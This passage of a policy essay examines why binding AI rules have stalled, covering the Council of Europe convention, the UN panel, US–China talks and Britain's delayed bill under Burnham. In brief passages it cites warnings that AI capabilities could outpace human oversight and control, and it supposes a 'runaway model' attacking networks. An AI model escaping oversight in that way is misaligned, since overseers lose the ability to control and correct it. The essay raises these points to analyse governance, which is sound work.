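One binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the European Union all signed that day. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other private companies, each country has to "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" and declaring what those are.

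The choice was a compromise. Euractiv reported during the negotiations that the United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a country opted to include companies. The European Commission pushed for covering companies. The Biden administration held the American position, so the reluctance did not begin with Donald Trump. One reason may have been that Congress had passed no law that would let a president promise much about private companies. Euractiv reported what governments wanted, which is not evidence that a company asked for the exemption.

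The convention contains a version of an if-then commitment. A country that considers some use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law must assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed. But the country makes both judgements itself, and the convention requires only the assessment. Britain had still not ratified the convention in November 2026, when campaigners asked Burnham to do so.

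The United Nations has concentrated on shared science. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss what to do. Under the resolution, the panel's reports are to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and its remit excludes military AI. If the panel concluded that a capability had become dangerous, no government would have to act. Governments don't have to act on the UN climate panel's reports either, but those reports have shaped treaties that others negotiated.

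The United States opposed even this. A month after the resolution, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts at "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, writes that Trump rejects Burnham's September campaign for global AI rules. The same UN speech brought a defence partnership on AI between Britain and the United States, which gives Britain another reason to avoid a quarrel.

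Washington has been readier to talk to Beijing directly. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

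The incident channel could be useful, since a government that sees a strange attack on its networks needs a way to ask whether a runaway model is responsible. But "human control" is vague enough that both countries could claim they already have it, as could a developer whose staff approve each new training run in a few seconds.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Decision-maker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
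| Companies at Seoul, 2024 | Risk above an "intolerable" threshold | The company | No development or deployment, in the extreme |
| Governments at Seoul, 2024 | Shared thresholds, still to be written | None | None |
| Britain's February 2024 position | Existing measures "no longer adequate" | Ministers | Targeted duties, not specified |
| Council of Europe convention | A use incompatible with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Each country | Consider a ban |
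| UN panel and dialogue | None | None | Reports and discussion |
| US–China statements, 2026 | None published | None | None |
| Manchester Compact, as proposed | None yet | None yet, though experts would check developers | None yet |

The companies' promises are the most complete entry in the table. Governments have generally been vaguer than the developers they are supposed to oversee, which counts against the view that the companies are responsible for the whole delay.

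### Company influence, rivalry and uncertainty

Critics of the British delay often blame both American influence and company influence. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, said the government had changed tack and was "siding instead with the US and Big Tech" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US*, 2025). Giving way to either would postpone the bill, but a campaigner would need to press a minister differently depending on which one the minister was giving way to.

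#### Company influence

The heads of the leading developers have access to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before he announced his guardrails, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the official account, he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on the pace of progress and on what governments should do. Burnham told a committee he had picked up from some people in the AI world that "intervention is needed", and that even they were becoming worried, according to the transcript his questioner published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

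If that is right, company access in this case made the government more willing to act. That doesn't tell us whether anyone asked Burnham to put international principles ahead of a British bill. Developers have a reason to want that order, because a compact among twenty governments is likely to be slower and weaker than a statute. But that doesn't show they asked for it, and the published accounts of these conversations contain no such request. The accounts of the Council of Europe negotiations, the votes on the UN panel and the US–China talks likewise describe what governments wanted, without showing that companies had asked for it.

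Companies can also influence a government without lobbying it. If ministers shelved the 2025 bill because they feared that developers would invest elsewhere, the developers got an outcome they might have wanted without asking for it, and meeting records would contain no evidence of this influence. This is the most plausible form of the charge against Britain, but it rests on one anonymous source.

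#### Rivalry between states

Fear of other governments is a better-supported explanation, and the timing of the British postponement fits it closely. On one account, ministers had a bill before Christmas, Trump took office in January 2025, and by late February the bill had slipped to the summer at the earliest. Understanding of AI risk did not get worse in those two months. Jackson reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, also warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with the Trump administration. Her party was in government, so she had little to gain from the accusation.

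Rivalry between the United States and China limits what Britain can achieve alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes Burnham's offer to have Britain act as an honest broker. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs both countries. Britain can suggest wording, but it can't make either country accept a limit that it thinks the other will evade.

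#### Real uncertainty

The AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. The institute believed, also with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

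British prime ministers have drawn opposite conclusions from uncertainty, so it can't be the whole explanation. Sunak treated ignorance as a reason not to legislate, while Burnham treated it as a reason to seek urgent agreement and gave the need for international principles as his reason for holding back a domestic bill. The condition for a law has therefore changed from understanding the risk to getting other countries to agree about it. That looks a little like the rising standard of proof in the tobacco case. A more charitable reading is that Burnham leads a different party, faces more alarming evidence and has a G20 presidency to use.

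Uncertainty explains Britain's position in 2023 fairly well, but fear of Washington is a better explanation for its position in 2025. It is too early to tell what explains the choice Burnham made in November 2026.

### Whether capacity has to come first

Defenders of building capacity before binding rules can point to arms control. In 1963, American, Soviet and British leaders banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. If nobody can verify a treaty, the countries that keep it are at a disadvantage. AI is harder to inspect than a test site, since a developer can copy a model's weights in secret and testers may miss what a model can do. The institute's warning about the limits of current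 methods supports this argument, because inspectors who can't tell whether a powerful model is safe can't certify that a country's models are safe.

This is a good reason to delay substantive rules, but Casper and colleagues' case for adopting process rules early, such as duties to report incidents or admit independent testers, also applies to treaties. The shelved British bill was a process rule. Waiting to pass it held capacity back, because it would have given the government's own institute a legal right to the models it now tests by invitation.

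The other problem with capacity is that a government never has enough of it. Suppose an institute needs 18 months to develop a reliable test for some danger, and developers release a new generation of models every six months. By the time the test is ready, it is three generations out of date. An official who sincerely wants better tests before agreeing to a rule can say every year that the tests aren't ready. Without a trigger, nobody can say when the preparation is over, so a sincere government ends up delaying the rule just as a stalling one would.

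Making one country's law wait for everyone's agreement adds to the problem. If the United States, China and the European Union each had a 60 percent chance of accepting a compact by November 2027, and decided independently, the chance that all three would accept is about 22 percent. They wouldn't decide independently, since the United States might agree only if China did, and that could raise or lower the figure. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests shows how long such a condition can last. Governments adopted it in 1996, but it takes effect only once 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China never have, so the treaty is still not in force, although governments have built a worldwide network of sensors to verify it and the network is operating.

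Setting a deadline for binding rules would help more than creating another institute. The negotiators who signed the ozone convention in 1985 asked for a conference on binding limits in 1987, if possible, and held it on time. Burnham could keep his preferred order but commit Britain to introducing the testing bill if the G20 has agreed nothing by the end of its 2027 summit. He would give up little if the summit succeeds, and developers who prefer one international standard would have a reason to help it succeed. He has accepted that governments may have to start applying safeguards before the summit because the technology is moving fast, but he has not said what would prompt them to start.
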